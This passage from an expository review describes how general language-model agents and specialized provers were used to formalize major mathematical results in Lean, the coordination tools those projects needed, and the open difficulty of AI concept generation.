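Tsoukalas and colleagues also see a shift from specially trained systems to simple loops around general language models. Two projects from 2026 support this view. OpenAI used the general model GPT-6 Astra to formalize its Navier–Stokes proof, and Anthropic used a general-purpose research model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, for Fermat's Last Theorem.

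But a simple loop was not enough for the longest projects. In Anthropic's first attempts on Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the team adopted Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which others. Agents use the map to choose their next task and can search ordinary-language descriptions of earlier theorems.

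Lu and colleagues also needed a shared plan and repeated reviews. They then used the same workflow with GPT-6 Astra to formalize a second part of MIP* = RE, which took about 12 days of working time, compared with 63 for the first part. The newer model probably helped, but so did the library and review system from the first project.

Axiom Prover's first place on Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization, with 264 problems solved, is evidence against the prediction. However, participants submit their own solutions, so the ranking also depends on who takes part and how much they spend. It also does not separate the effect of specialized training from that of the agent's design. The prediction therefore looks right about models trained only to write Lean, but large formalizations still benefit from software built specially to coordinate the work.

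### Building new theory

Research also involves choosing questions, inventing definitions and connecting results. Jiang and colleagues, including Terence Tao, list five priorities for the field: better data and evaluation, ways to represent how mathematical ideas relate, AI systems that can generate conjectures and concepts, reliable connections between these systems and other tools, and better ways for them to work with people.

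Concept generation is particularly hard to fit into a search like AlphaProof Nexus. The agent may add definitions to its file, but it succeeds only if it proves the target theorem. It gets no credit for a definition that would make other theorems easier to prove. Lean can check whether a definition is valid, but not whether it is useful.

People sometimes find a better concept for a proof after it is written. GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős problem 1 by constructing a sequence of matrices. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom reinterpreted it in terms of lattices, regular grids of points in space, which he found more natural. The Lean proof was already complete, so his reinterpretation improved the explanation without making the theorem more certain.

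Jiang and colleagues therefore separate three things that outsiders might reproduce: the formal proof, the process that found it, and the mathematical argument. With AlphaProof Nexus, the search is the part that outsiders can't repeat. For the Riemann hypothesis, outsiders have so far reproduced only the check of the proof. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) orders that day's three fluid and number theory results by how "digested" they were, with the Riemann proof last. On a first look, Tao found that the proof draws on much of the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures and theorems linking number theory to other fields. Mathematicians will have to read much more of it to find out whether it also contains new theory.
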